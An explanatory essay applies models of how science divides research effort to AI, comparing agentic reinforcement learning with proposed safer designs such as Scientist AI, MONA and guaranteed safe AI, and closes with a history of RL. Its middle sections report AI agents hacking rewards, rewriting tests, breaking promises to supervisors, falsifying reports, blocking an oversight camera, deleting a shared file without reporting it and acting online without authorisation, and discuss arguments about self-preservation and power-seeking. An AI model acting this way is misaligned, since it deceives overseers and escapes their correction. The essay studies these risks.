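# How research communities divide effort between safer and riskier approaches to AI

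## What is being divided, and two meanings of "risky"

The division of cognitive labour is the way a research community spreads its people, money and equipment over rival approaches to the same problem. Philosophers of science and economists have built mathematical models of it since about 1990, largely to find out when a community of sensible individuals will concentrate on one approach and neglect the others. In artificial intelligence, most effort at the leading companies now goes into agentic reinforcement learning (agentic RL), which trains a model by rewarding the outcomes of long sequences of actions it takes with tools or in software environments. Some researchers think this is a more dangerous way to build capable AI than some alternatives, and far fewer people work on those alternatives. Whether these mathematical models explain the imbalance depends on what a community divides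 and what "riskier" means.

### Kitcher's chemists

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), the philosopher Philip Kitcher posed the problem with an invented moment in the history of chemistry. In the 1770s nearly every European chemist explained burning by phlogiston, a substance that supposedly escaped from anything on fire. By 1804 Antoine Lavoisier's new chemistry had replaced that theory. Suppose that before noon on 23 April 1787 the evidence supports phlogiston to degree 0.51 and the new chemistry to degree 0.49, and that at noon Lavoisier performs an experiment that swaps the two numbers. If every chemist rationally works on the better-supported theory, they all work on phlogiston in the morning and all switch to the new chemistry once they hear the result. No individual has made a mistake, but anyone responsible for the whole community would think this a bad use of chemists,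 because the two theories are almost equally well supported and nobody is finding out what the other one can do.

Kitcher's argument does not depend on exact numbers. He allows that a theory's support may be a vague range, or that reasonable people may weigh the evidence differently. He claims only that a community is sometimes better off with a stubborn minority, even when everyone could reasonably agree that the minority's theory is worse. Joseph Priestley, for example, went on defending phlogiston after almost all his colleagues had given it up. In the 1920s and 1930s the geologist Alexander du Toit kept working on continental drift, although geophysicists had apparently rigorous arguments that no force could move a continent. Kitcher thinks science did well to have both men, even though Priestley was wrong and du Toit was right.

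A community can divide its effort among methods as well as theories. In another of Kitcher's stories, chemists want to find the structure of an important molecule and have two methods, X-ray photographs and guesswork with toy models. Everyone agrees that X-rays give any one chemist the better chance, so everyone uses them, and they never find the answer, because only the toy models would have produced it. Kitcher also calculates the best split, and argues that competition for a prize can bring researchers closer to it than a pure love of truth. The AI case looks more like a choice between methods than a choice between theories. A paradigm is a broad way of building AI systems, with its own training methods, tools, skills and measures of success, and people can use one without believing that it is true.

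### Believing and pursuing

An obvious reply to Kitcher is that a chemist can believe one theory and work on another. In the 1970s, the philosopher Larry Laudan distinguished accepting a theory from pursuing it. In *Rationally warranted promise*, Duerr and Fischer (2025) adopt Peter Achinstein's definition of pursuit, which covers making an idea precise, applying it in new areas, drawing out its consequences and testing them, without taking a stand on whether the idea is true or even probable. They argue that deciding whether to pursue an idea means weighing costs and benefits, where the benefit depends on how valuable a result would be and how likely the work is to produce it. On that view, an idea that is unlikely to succeed can be more worth pursuing than a likelier one if it takes fewer resources.

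Kitcher anticipated this reply and thought it insufficient. A scientist who wants only to reach true beliefs should pursue the theory she believes, since working on one that is probably false is a poor way to reach them. Working on the less probable theory starts to look rational only when she considers what other scientists are doing.

Šešelja, Kosolosky and Straßer, in *The Rationality of Scientific Reasoning in the Context of Pursuit*, are less strict about this. They say it is rational for Y to pursue X if and only if pursuing X serves the goals Z. Y can be one scientist or a whole field, and the answers can differ. A field may hold that several theories deserve work while each member works on only one. Thomas Kuhn had argued that science needs its members to disagree about which theory is best, since otherwise they would all work on the same one. Šešelja and colleagues answer that agreeing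 that several theories are worth pursuing would work just as well.

That seems right, but it doesn't resolve Kitcher's difficulty. Researchers in a field can agree that a neglected approach deserves attention even if none of them wants to work on it. An AI researcher can consistently say that somebody ought to work on a safer paradigm and then take a job training agents.

The answer also depends on the budget. Šešelja and colleagues imagine a funder with two equally promising candidates and a third that is slightly less promising. Funding one of the top two would use all the money, while funding the other would leave enough for the third. The expensive candidate is as good as any other on its own, but the two cheaper ones together may well be the better choice.

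### Exploring and exploiting

Kitcher's chemists know how good their options are, but usually nobody does, and the only way to learn is to try them. Pesonen describes the resulting dilemma in *Highly idealized models of scientific inquiry as conceptual systems*. One wants to keep using the option that has worked so far, but one can't tell which is better without occasionally trying the other. Exploitation is using the option that looks best, and exploration is trying the rest.

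The standard mathematical version is the bandit problem, named after slot machines. *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?* (Wu and O'Connor, 2022) describes a gambler choosing among machines that each pay out with their own fixed probability. The gambler does not know these probabilities, and each pull used to learn about one machine cannot be used on another. Some simple rules do well, such as playing the best-looking machine most of the time and a different one with some small probability, perhaps reducing that probability as results accumulate.

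A lone gambler has to do both jobs, but a community could divide them by permanently assigning a few laboratories to the less promising options and having them report to everyone else. Wu and O'Connor point out that this would take coordination and good communication but no difference of opinion. The aim is transient diversity, a period in which the community tries several options for long enough to judge them before settling on one. More diversity is not always better, because time spent on a worse option is time away from a better one, and in medicine the delay harms patients.

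Kitcher's chemists would divide their effort as a hedge, in case one method fails. The gambler explores because the estimates themselves may be wrong, which is a separate reason for splitting a community. A low opinion of some safer way of building AI might rest on thorough testing, or it might only reflect that hardly anyone has tried it, and it is hard for people outside the work to tell which.

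Bandit models assume that the options are separate and that everybody knows the full list. Wu and O'Connor give the example of a drug that physicians stop prescribing and studying because it compares poorly with its rival, even though it would have worked very well in combination with a third treatment. AI paradigms aren't separate options either, because they share parts.

### From predicting text to acting

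The main shared part is pretraining. Developers adjust a large language model's internal numbers until it is good at predicting the next piece of text in an enormous fixed collection, much of it from the web. The model learns to imitate what people have written, and pretraining doesn't reward it for bringing about any outcome.

Reinforcement learning (RL) uses scores where pretraining uses examples. The model produces something, a rule or a second model grades it, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The first widespread use on language models was RL from human feedback, in which the score reflects which answers people prefer. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, a survey of more than five hundred works, describe this as a decision problem with a single step. The model sees a prompt, gives one response $a$, receives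 one score $r(a)$, and the episode ends. Training maximises the expected score:

$$J = \mathbb{E}[r(a)]$$

Agentic RL makes the episode longer. The model observes part of its environment, acts, observes what happened and acts again, for $T$ steps, and training maximises

$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^{t} R(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

Here $s_t$ is the state of the environment at step $t$, $a_t$ is the action the model takes, $R$ is the reward, and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. An action can be a piece of text, a call to a tool such as a search engine, or a command that changes the environment. Many of the rewards may be zero. In *AgentGym-RL* (2025), the environment returns one number between 0 and 1 after the last turn, based on how well the model completed the task. In a coding task, the model might read a bug report, search the files,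 edit some of them, run the tests and edit again. If the tests pass at the end, training reinforces the whole sequence.

An agent, in this literature, is a system that perceives its surroundings, plans, uses tools, keeps a memory and adapts its course over many steps. Systems have these abilities to different degrees and can have them without agentic RL. For example, a programmer can wrap an ordinary language model in software that passes its requests to tools and feeds back the results. According to Zhang and colleagues, agentic RL turns abilities that began as fixed, hand-built components into things the model has learned to do well. *Rethinking Agentic Reinforcement Learning In Large Language Models* (2026) singles out long-horizon planning, tool use and persistent memory.

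The boundary between single-step and agentic RL is awkward in some cases. Zhang and colleagues still count it as single-step RL when a model reasons at great length about a mathematics problem and then gives one answer, graded right or wrong by a rule. Any estimate of how much effort goes into agentic RL will depend partly on how such work is classified.

### Hazard and long shots

When critics call agentic RL riskier than the alternatives, they mean hazard, the harm a technology may do to the world if it succeeds. A "safer" alternative is a paradigm whose proponents argue that it is less likely to produce systems with harmful goals of their own, though their argument could be mistaken.

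Philosophers of science use "risky" differently. In *The Natural Selection of Conservative Science*, O'Connor (2019) calls science risky if it will probably fail but brings great rewards if it works. In her simulations, a conservative laboratory succeeds with 80 per cent of its projects and earns one unit of credit for each success. A risk-taking laboratory succeeds at most 38 per cent of the time and earns between 2 and 20 units for each success, and between a quarter and a half of such laboratories never succeed. This meaning does not involve harm to outsiders, so "long-shot research" is a less confusing name.

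The examples in this table show that the two properties vary independently. All but the nuclear weapon come from O'Connor, though she does not sort them by hazard.

| | Likely to work | Long shot |
|---|---|---|
| **Low hazard** | Documenting the features of a new species of newt | Garrett Lisi's attempt at a unified theory of physics |
| **High hazard** | Building another nuclear weapon to a proven design | Spraying reflective particles from balloons to cool the planet |

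Critics of agentic RL would place it at the bottom left, and they worry in large part because it works. A safer paradigm belongs in the top row if its proponents are right, and probably at the top right for now, since it would have to catch up with existing systems. Philosophers' findings about "risky science" therefore apply to the *safer* side of the AI case. If hiring or grant-giving tends to drive out long shots, we should expect too little work on safer alternatives, and a funder who answered a general call for "riskier research" by backing more hazardous AI would have got the advice backwards.

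Hazard bears on whether a technology is worth pursuing. Šešelja and colleagues distinguish whether a line of work would serve knowledge from whether it is worth doing once ethical and social goals also count, and for technologies the second question includes the dangers. Developing nuclear weapons produced evidence for theories in nuclear physics, but there were still good reasons to think it should not happen. They also hold that work can responsibly be judged worth doing in the second sense only if it would serve knowledge. Applied to AI, this would mean that a safer paradigm needs some real prospect of working as well as low hazard.

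Trying an option can also do harm, whatever the result. Wu and O'Connor mention nuclear tests, which contaminate the ground no matter how much physicists learn from them, and conclude that diversity of practice is not always worth promoting. An ordinary bandit model does not represent either sort of harm, because one slot machine can be worse than another only by paying out less often.

### What a toy model can establish

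Models of scientific communities are very simple. O'Connor's has a hundred laboratories of two types and a rule for which of them train the next generation. Such a model most readily provides what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agent-Based Modeling in the Philosophy of Science* (2023) calls a how-possibly explanation, a statement of the form "it is possible that *p* because *q*".

In O'Connor's simulations, stiffer competition between laboratories helped risk-taking spread, because the very few laboratories at the top were mostly those whose gambles had succeeded. The philosopher Kyle Stanford had suggested, plausibly, that fierce competition for academic posts makes science more cautious. O'Connor does not conclude that competition makes real science bold, and notes that the model ignores the pressure on young researchers to publish something quickly. But anyone who argues that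 competition makes science cautious now has to explain more fully how it does so.

In *What is the Epistemic Function of Highly Idealized Agent-Based Models*, Frey and Šešelja think that showing something is possible has very little value on its own. They cite the economist Paul Pfleiderer's joke about a model that proves people should drink alcohol all day because it leaves out liver disease, drunk driving and job loss. They argue that learning anything about actual science requires checking that a model's results hold when its parameter values change and when more realistic assumptions replace the crude ones. Pesonen adds that nobody has calibrated the current models against data or validated them, and recommends using them to aid understanding and generate hypotheses.

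A model of AI research therefore gains little support just from predicting that everyone ends up on one approach. Researchers would converge if they were all chasing the same prize, if misleading early results had put them off the alternatives, if companies had already spent heavily on equipment that suits only one method, or if agentic RL were the best method available. To tell these causes apart, we need evidence of what researchers knew about the alternatives, when they dropped them, and what they would have gained by continuing with them.

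## Why agentic RL is called riskier, and what the safer candidates are

The case against agentic RL starts with its rewards, which usually measure an outcome, such as whether a program passes its tests. There is often more than one way to get that outcome. A coding model may pass the tests by fixing the bug or by rewriting the tests. If the scoring program doesn't detect the rewriting, training reinforces it as readily as it would have reinforced the fix. Researchers use the term "reward hacking" for getting a high score without doing the job that the score should measure.

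### From rewarded outcomes to hidden aims

Training can also spread a habit that nobody rewards directly. Suppose that in a fifth of its attempts a model first works out how the grader will score its answer, and that these attempts succeed 60 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for the rest. If each round of training makes attempts more common in proportion to their success, the habit's share rises to 23 per cent after one round and 61 per cent after ten. Evolutionary biologists describe the same process with the Price equation, which in its simplest form is

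$$\Delta \bar{z} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w, z)}{\bar{w}}$$

Here $z$ is how strongly an attempt shows some trait, $w$ is how strongly selection favours that attempt, and a bar marks an average. The trait becomes more common whenever it correlates with success, whatever the reason.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies this equation to RL. In its simplest experiment, a table of 512 prompts with 16 possible actions each stood in for a language model. The reward depended on a hidden quality of each action, and each action also had a trait that did not affect the reward. The trait spread when it correlated positively with quality and declined when the correlation was negative. The equation nearly guarantees that result in such a simple setting, so the experiment is better as an illustration than as evidence about large models.

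This process can shape more of a model's behavior when tasks are long. The objective in agentic RL adds up the rewards from every step, so an action at step 3 gets credit for what happens at step 300. This is how a model learns to plan, but it can also learn to prepare a cheat long before the cheat is rewarded. A few things, such as wider permissions or fewer interruptions, also make many different tasks easier. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) draws on theoretical work which concludes that a sufficiently capable goal-directed system will tend to preserve itself and acquire power whatever its final goal is, because both help with almost any goal. A supervisor who might switch the system off is then an obstacle. This is the most speculative step in the argument, because it assumes that training produces something like a general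 goal, when it might only produce a large collection of local habits.

Developers can't reliably read a model's aims from its internals, and the reasoning a model writes out omits some of what affects its actions. Good behaviour doesn't reveal a model's aims either. One model might keep its promises because its developers want it to, and another because graders give higher scores for it. As long as the graders reward what the developers want, the two behave identically. More training of the same kind can't separate them, because both get full marks.

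### Evidence from training runs

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to distinguish these two possibilities. The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, define reward-seeking as how much a model's behaviour depends on its information about what the grader rewards. To measure it, they varied this information by training two copies of a model on different sets of invented memos, news articles and papers, with about 4,600 documents each for the grader's and the users' preferences. In one copy's documents, for example, the grader preferred double quotation marks in code and users preferred single ones, while in the other copy's documents these preferences were reversed. None of the documents described AI models obeying anyone. The researchers then gave both copies programming tasks and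 looked at which style they used.

They needed the second party because in early trials, when the documents described only one party's preference, models often inferred that others shared it. Setting the grader against somebody else removes that ambiguity. The measure compares how often a feature, such as double quotation marks, turns up in the two copies' code:

$$\Delta = \log\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} - \log\frac{p_2}{1-p_2}$$

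Here $p_1$ is the feature's rate in the copy whose documents say the grader prefers the feature, and $p_2$ is its rate in the copy whose documents say the other party prefers it. A positive $\Delta$ means the code follows the grader's preference.

Højmark and colleagues first tried the method on models they had trained to please one party, and it mostly identified the right one. They then applied it to four checkpoints, or saved stages, of the RL run behind OpenAI's o3, which focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, later checkpoints followed the grader more, whether it conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or European law. When the documents set two of those other parties against each other, the results changed comparatively little during training. The trend was clear on two of the four main evaluations and mixed on the other two, one of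 which was a set of ordinary agentic programming exercises.

The most striking result came from a test of honesty, in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and could then finish its task only by using it. An early checkpoint broke the promise 40 per cent of the time if the documents said that the grader rewarded finished tasks, and 24 per cent if they said that it rewarded honesty. A late checkpoint broke it 87 per cent of the time in the first case and 9 per cent in the second. The late checkpoint had broken the promise about as often before reading any of the documents, so they did not teach it to lie. The results show that its honesty depended heavily on what the grader would reward, and that this dependence had grown during training. A second test, in which the model could succeed by falsifying a report, gave the same pattern.

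This evidence all comes from one company's training run, and the models customers use have had further safety training. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after RL, and did not find the effect. It was a course project on a much less capable model, so it doesn't overturn the o3 result, but it is evidence against the idea that any amount of RL on gradable tasks will make any model a reward-seeker.

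The amount and variety of training may affect how common reward-seeking becomes. A habit such as checking for empty lists helps in some programming tasks, whereas working out what the grader will reward helps almost everywhere. As the tasks become more varied, each local habit gets a smaller share of the reinforcement, while the general strategy still gets all of it. *Physics of RL* illustrates this with a toy model in which reward-seeking can start out extremely rare and still dominate by the end if the training is diverse enough. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), van der Weij and colleagues introduce Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework that quantifies the pressures making a trait more or less common during RL. It predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, including reward-seeking.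 They tested the framework on several RL pipelines and models. If the prediction holds for frontier models, developers face a trade-off, because varied training also makes agents useful in unfamiliar situations.

### How much depends on the developer

One reply is that some companies' agents behave far better than others'. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. One test measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It covers twenty models and averages each model's rate over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a typical case in which an agent told to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

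In Gray Swan's test, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent. OpenAI and Anthropic models had the seven lowest rates. But the rates varied nearly as much within Google alone, where Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0 per cent of runs and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 per cent, compared with 62.8 per cent for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Agentic RL is the common way to train such agents, so it can't by itself explain such large differences. Better graders, closer monitoring or more safety training might, though the test measures only how often models cheat and not the causes.

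RL can also spread good traits. OpenAI researchers reported in 2026 that rewarding truthfulness and willingness to accept correction, in realistic scenarios, improved a model's behaviour on several other alignment tests. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, reproduced the main findings on one small open model but got much weaker results on others. The Price equation would lead us to expect that RL can spread good traits, because selection favours traits that correlate with reward. A developer who can measure honesty well can therefore select for it.

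The o3 experiments point to a problem with relying on the low cheating rates, because a model that is very good at working out what its graders want should also do well on a cheating test. Højmark and colleagues quote one case in which the newer GPT-5.5 treated their conflict between grader and users as a test, and sided with the users. Cheating can also spread between agents. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments on six frontier models with 20,111 agents. Agents that rarely cheated alone cheated 94 per cent of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Where an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34 per cent still cheated. Rates measured on agents working alone may therefore be a poor guide to how agents behave in teams.

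Britain's AI Security Institute found cheating in every one of its capability evaluations (*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*). In August 2026, Stokel-Walker reported that agents had also acted outside the test environment, taking unauthorised actions online during a British evaluation (*Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*).

In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, a post adapted from an internal Anthropic document, evhub (2025) judged most current language models to be pretty well aligned but was still very worried about future ones. According to Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026), tests of today's models can't show what the next generation will do.

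There is good evidence that outcome-based RL can push a model towards pleasing its grader, and that this effect can strengthen as training continues. There is also good evidence that developers can counter it, at least for the behaviour they measure. The alternatives have not had a comparable test at the same level of capability, and the case that they are safer rests mainly on arguments about how they work.

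### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, wants to build AI that is highly intelligent and has no goals to hide. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues set out the design, called Scientist AI, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). A world model generates theories to explain the available data, and an inference machine uses those theories to answer questions. Both keep track of their uncertainty so that the system doesn't rely entirely on one theory. LawZero, the nonprofit developing Scientist AI, describes agency as a combination of intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances (the actions open to a system). It aims to make the system as intelligent as possible while limiting its goals and affordances.

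The 2026 safety case by Bengio and colleagues focuses on what they call implicit agency, or goal-directed behaviour that the designers never specified and may be unable to detect. They think it has two sources. Pretraining teaches a model to imitate people, so the model may pick up human drives such as self-preservation. RL then rewards outputs for their effect on whoever judges them. This concern is broader than the one about agentic RL because it applies even to a language model trained without RL.

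Bengio and colleagues propose to remedy imitation by changing the training data, a conversion they call contextualisation. Suppose the sentence "vitamin C cures colds" appears on a website. An ordinary language model learns that people write such sentences. Scientist AI's dataset would instead record that the claim appeared on that website on a particular date, with the claim's truth as a separate unknown that has its own probability. Training must consider the truth of a claim as one possible explanation of why somebody made it, so a user should be able to ask whether something is true and get more than a guess at what people would say.

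The resulting Predictor takes a question $y$ and a context $x$ and returns a probability $Q(y \mid x)$. Training pushes this probability towards the Bayesian posterior $P_n(y \mid x)$, which an ideal reasoner would assign after starting from a fixed prior and seeing all $n$ items of data. The requirement that deals with RL is consequence-invariance, which means that no training signal may depend on the effects of releasing a prediction. This rules out some practices that look harmless, such as choosing between two saved versions of the Predictor by checking which one's published forecasts came true. A forecaster can improve its record by influencing events.

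When the wider system needs to act, separate code that developers can inspect takes the action. The Predictor also serves as a guardrail. It estimates how much releasing an answer would raise the odds of some specified harm, compared with withholding the answer, and the system withholds it if the increase is above a threshold.

Training could still produce a dangerous Predictor by accident, so Bengio and colleagues prove a bound on the probability:

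$$\nu_t\{Q : Q \text{ is dangerous}\} \leq C_{\text{bad}} \cdot R_{\text{shell}}$$

The left side is the chance that training has produced a dangerous Predictor by step $t$. The right side comes from sorting all possible Predictors into bands by loss, which measures how far they are from the ideal posterior. $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the fraction of dangerous Predictors in the worst band before training, and $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the most that training can multiply that fraction within a band. To use invented numbers, if one Predictor in a trillion were dangerous and training could make them a thousand times more common, the chance would be at most one in a billion. Nobody has measured the real numbers.

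Bengio and colleagues prove the inequality but only argue that its right side is small. They say serious harm would require the Predictor to underestimate danger on many questions in a coordinated way, which random errors are very unlikely to do. Sorting by loss also deals with one form of hitchhiking. If more accurate Predictors tended to be more dangerous, the accurate bands would contain a larger fraction of dangerous Predictors, and the bound already uses the worst band. But danger might also correlate with something else that training favours, such as being easy for a neural network to learn, and $C_{\text{bad}}$ has to account for that.

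The most doubtful step in the argument is its counting of errors. If a network contained a small internal process that pursued a goal, that process could produce thousands of coordinated errors at once, so the number of errors would poorly indicate how rare such networks are. Bengio and colleagues reply that this pattern of errors should be rare at any given loss, whatever causes it. They also require the system to express its reasoning in natural-language statements with mutually consistent probabilities, which would make a hidden plan harder to sustain. They admit that this doesn't fully solve the problem, since a network might hold information that it can't express in such statements.

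The safety case also has engineering gaps. It lists requirements for contextualisation but gives no algorithm that meets them. It assumes that separating claims from facts will generalise to subjects where the data contain few established facts. It excludes honest mistakes, deliberate misuse and attempts to fool the Predictor with specially designed questions, and it doesn't show that the ideal posterior would identify every relevant danger. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes much the same scope in plainer language and promises experiments to test the assumptions.

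### Proofs, services and short-sighted training

Guaranteed safe AI requires a proof about what a model will do and puts less weight on what happens inside it. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues describe three parts. A world model is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces either a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or a bound on the probability that it doesn't. The system could be a neural network that nobody understands, as long as the verifier can produce the proof.

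A proof can cover every case that the world model describes, while testing covers only the cases somebody thought to try. But a proof that a chemical plant's controller never lets the pressure exceed a limit is of little use if the world model omits a corroded valve. For a general assistant on the open internet, the world model would have to describe how people respond to what they read, and the specification would have to define harm. Better automated theorem-proving makes verification easier but does little to solve either problem. The approach looks most promising where engineers already have good equations and clear limits, and it needs a way to detect at run time when the world no longer matches the model.

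In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), K. Eric Drexler questions whether anybody needs a general agent and proposes comprehensive AI services instead, a large collection of systems that each deliver a bounded result with bounded resources and in bounded time. Translating a document, designing a circuit, and training a new AI system would each be a service. Together, the services could do everything that one superintelligent agent could do, including the research needed to improve AI. No single component would need a long-running goal about the state of the world. The safety claim rests on the bounds on each service and on people using systems with different training to check one another.

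Drexler also objects to the usual way of talking about RL. A reward is information that a training algorithm uses to adjust a system, and it doesn't follow that the resulting system wants reward. This is logically correct, and Højmark and colleagues likewise accept that a model can act in ways that earn high reward without representing reward at all. But the distinction can offer limited reassurance, because the behaviour of their late o3 checkpoint still depended strongly on what the grader rewarded. The industry has also moved away from Drexler's picture of separate services. A single general model now handles conversation, programming and research, because skills learnt in one area help in others. One could still limit each job the model does, but the separation between services would then depend on how people deploy it.

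Myopic optimisation changes RL itself. In *MONA* (2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind remove the link between an early action and a later reward. Ordinary RL adjusts the action at step $t$ according to

$$\sum_{k=t}^{T-1} \gamma^{k-t} R(s_k, a_k)$$

which includes everything that follows. MONA uses only

$$R(s_t, a_t) + A(s_t, a_t)$$

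where $A$ is an overseer's approval of the action. The overseer may think ahead and approve a step because it looks useful for later, but training never checks whether the step in fact led to a higher score. A model therefore gets no reinforcement for a preparatory move whose only merit is that it makes a later cheat work.

Farquhar and colleagues tried this in three small environments. In one, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program, and its reward depended on passing those tests. With ordinary RL, the model learned to write tests that were too easy. With MONA, the tests had to satisfy the overseer when the model wrote them, and it did not learn to make them too easy. In another, a simulated agent earned reward for pushing boxes into a hole, and a camera was supposed to stop it after one box. The agent trained with ordinary RL learned to block the camera with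 a box and keep pushing others in, while the agent trained with MONA did not.

With MONA, a model can still cheat within a single step or learn to please its overseer instead of its grader. MONA can also make a model less capable, because RL sometimes discovers a strategy whose early moves look pointless to an expert, and MONA won't reinforce those moves if the overseer can't see their value. How much capability is lost depends on how often valuable strategies are of that kind, which can't be determined from three small environments.

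### Which candidates compete with agents

People often list these proposals together as alternatives to agentic RL, although some of them would work alongside it.

| Candidate | What acts in the world | What its safety rests on | Relation to agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientist AI as a research tool | People who use its predictions | Training that ignores the effects of predictions | Replaces them in some work |
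| Scientist AI as a guardrail | An agent, which may come from agentic RL | Honest and adequate estimates of harm | Checks them |
| Guaranteed safe AI | Any system with a valid proof | A sound world model and specification | Mostly checks them |
| AI services | Many systems with bounded tasks | Limits on each task, and separation between systems | Replaces general agents |
| MONA | An agent | An overseer who can judge each step | Changes how developers train them |

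Kitcher argues for supporting a less popular method because the popular one may fail. That reasoning applies to alternatives to agentic RL, but not to guardrails for agents, which are most useful if agentic RL succeeds and companies deploy agents everywhere. LawZero expects Scientist AI to both aid research and monitor companies' agents, so only some of the work on it counts as work on a different way to build AI.

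Checking an agent's actions is also harder than answering a neutral question. An agent that searches widely for ways to finish its task will sometimes find an action that the guardrail wrongly rates as harmless, and if developers train the agent with the guardrail in place, RL will reinforce whatever gets through. The safety case by Bengio and colleagues excludes adversarial questions, but the agent's search would keep producing them. A guardrail could still block a great deal of harm, but its safety record as a predictor wouldn't guarantee that it is reliable as a guardrail.

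### Whether a tool can stay a tool

Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested in 2012 that advanced AI could be a "tool AI" that works like Google Maps, which calculates a route and leaves the driving to someone else. Critics have usually raised two objections to this idea, and both apply to Scientist AI.

One is that users will turn the tool into an agent. It takes very little code. For each action $a$ that is available, ask the Predictor how likely the user's goal would be if the system took that action, and then carry out the best one:

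$$a^{*} = \arg\max_{a} Q(\text{goal} \mid do(a))$$

Repeating this after every step produces an agent. Bengio and colleagues say their guarantees concern goals that arise inside the Predictor and don't prevent anyone from using it in an agentic system. LawZero is itself researching agentic extensions.

Their best reply is that such an agent's goal would be written down where people can read it, and that the same honest Predictor could warn about an action's side effects. That would be a real improvement over a goal that training has buried in a network's weights, but it would help less if the goal's writer is malicious or careless, or if the goal leaves out something important and the search finds an action that exploits the omission. Anyone with access to the weights could also train the Predictor further by ordinary RL, and the safety case would no longer apply. A safe predictor therefore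 needs rules, in addition to the mathematics, about who may modify it and for what purpose.

The other objection is that tools will lose to agents. The essayist Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that a company that lets its AI act directly will beat one that requires a person to approve every action, because waiting for approval slows the system down. Branwen also argued that a system that can choose its own actions should become more intelligent, because it can decide what data to collect and what to compute next. For example, suppose a machine fails above some unknown setting between 1 and 1,000. A learner who chooses which settings to test can find the limit in about ten tests by halving the range each time, whereas one who receives results for random settings may need hundreds.

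The economic argument is strong where speed matters and mistakes are easy to reverse. It is weaker in work such as drug development, where laboratory tests and clinical trials take far longer than human approval of a plan, and where a wrong decision is expensive. Drexler would add that a fast automatic system needn't be a general agent, since a car's emergency brakes act without human approval and do only one job.

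Scientist AI partly accepts Gwern's technical argument. Its design includes a component called the Explainer, which learns to choose what to compute by proposing the intermediate statements most useful for answering a question. Developers can train it for accuracy on fixed data without rewarding any effect on the world. Choosing experiments is harder to fit into this design. A predictor can estimate which experiment would be most informative, and a person or a simple program can then order it, but the predictor can't learn from the results until a later training run. An agent can keep practising on problems it sets itself, which is a large advantage in fields such as programming, where it can check its own answers.

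LawZero says its design has no trade-off between accuracy and safety. Even if this is true of predictions, it doesn't answer Gwern, who is comparing accurate predictions with finished work. The useful comparison would test a predictor with auditable code around it against an agent trained with agentic RL, using the same tasks and computing budget, and measure how much more the agent gets done.

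## How the AI field turned to agentic RL, and where effort goes now

About ten years ago, the most ambitious AI labs placed their main hope in agents trained with RL. They then largely dropped them for language models, and returned to agents once language models were good enough to build them on.

### Agents that learned from games

In December 2013 DeepMind, then a small London company, described a neural network that learned to play seven Atari video games from the screen pixels, with the score as its reward. The network beat earlier methods on six of the games and an expert human on three. Google bought DeepMind the next month. In March 2016 the company's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, four games to one. AlphaGo first learned by imitating human games. Its successor AlphaGo Zero, announced in October 2017, learned only by playing against itself, and after three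 days it beat the version that had played Lee by 100 games to 0.

These results showed that a system could go beyond human knowledge of a game through trial and error. RL was the most visible approach at the laboratories aiming for general intelligence, though most commercial machine learning systems were trained on labelled examples to do tasks such as sorting photographs or translating text.

In December 2016, OpenAI tried to take agents beyond games by releasing Universe, software that let an agent operate ordinary programs, including a web browser, through a screen, keyboard and mouse. Companies now train agents to do almost exactly this, but in 2016 it hardly worked, because an untrained agent presses keys at random. If a task needs 20 correct actions in a row and each step offers ten choices, a random agent succeeds on average once in $10^{20}$ attempts, and RL has nothing to reinforce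 until the agent succeeds. Early rewards are easier to get in Atari and Go, since an untrained agent scores a few Atari points by accident, and when a Go program plays itself, one side always wins.

### Text first, and a small role for RL

In June 2018 OpenAI published GPT-1, a network trained to predict the next word in a collection of books. GPT-2 followed in 2019 and GPT-3 in 2020. GPT-3 could do many tasks after seeing a few examples in its prompt, although OpenAI had not used rewards to train it on any of them. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* calls 2018 to 2023 the era of pretraining scaling, and says pretraining compute grew a millionfold from GPT-1 to GPT-4.

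Game-playing agents kept improving early in this period. In 2019 OpenAI's system for the team game Dota 2 beat the reigning world champions, and DeepMind's AlphaStar reached grandmaster level at StarCraft II. But mastering one game helped little with the next, whereas one language model could be put to thousands of uses. In 2021 OpenAI closed its robotics team, which had used RL to teach a robot hand to solve a Rubik's cube.

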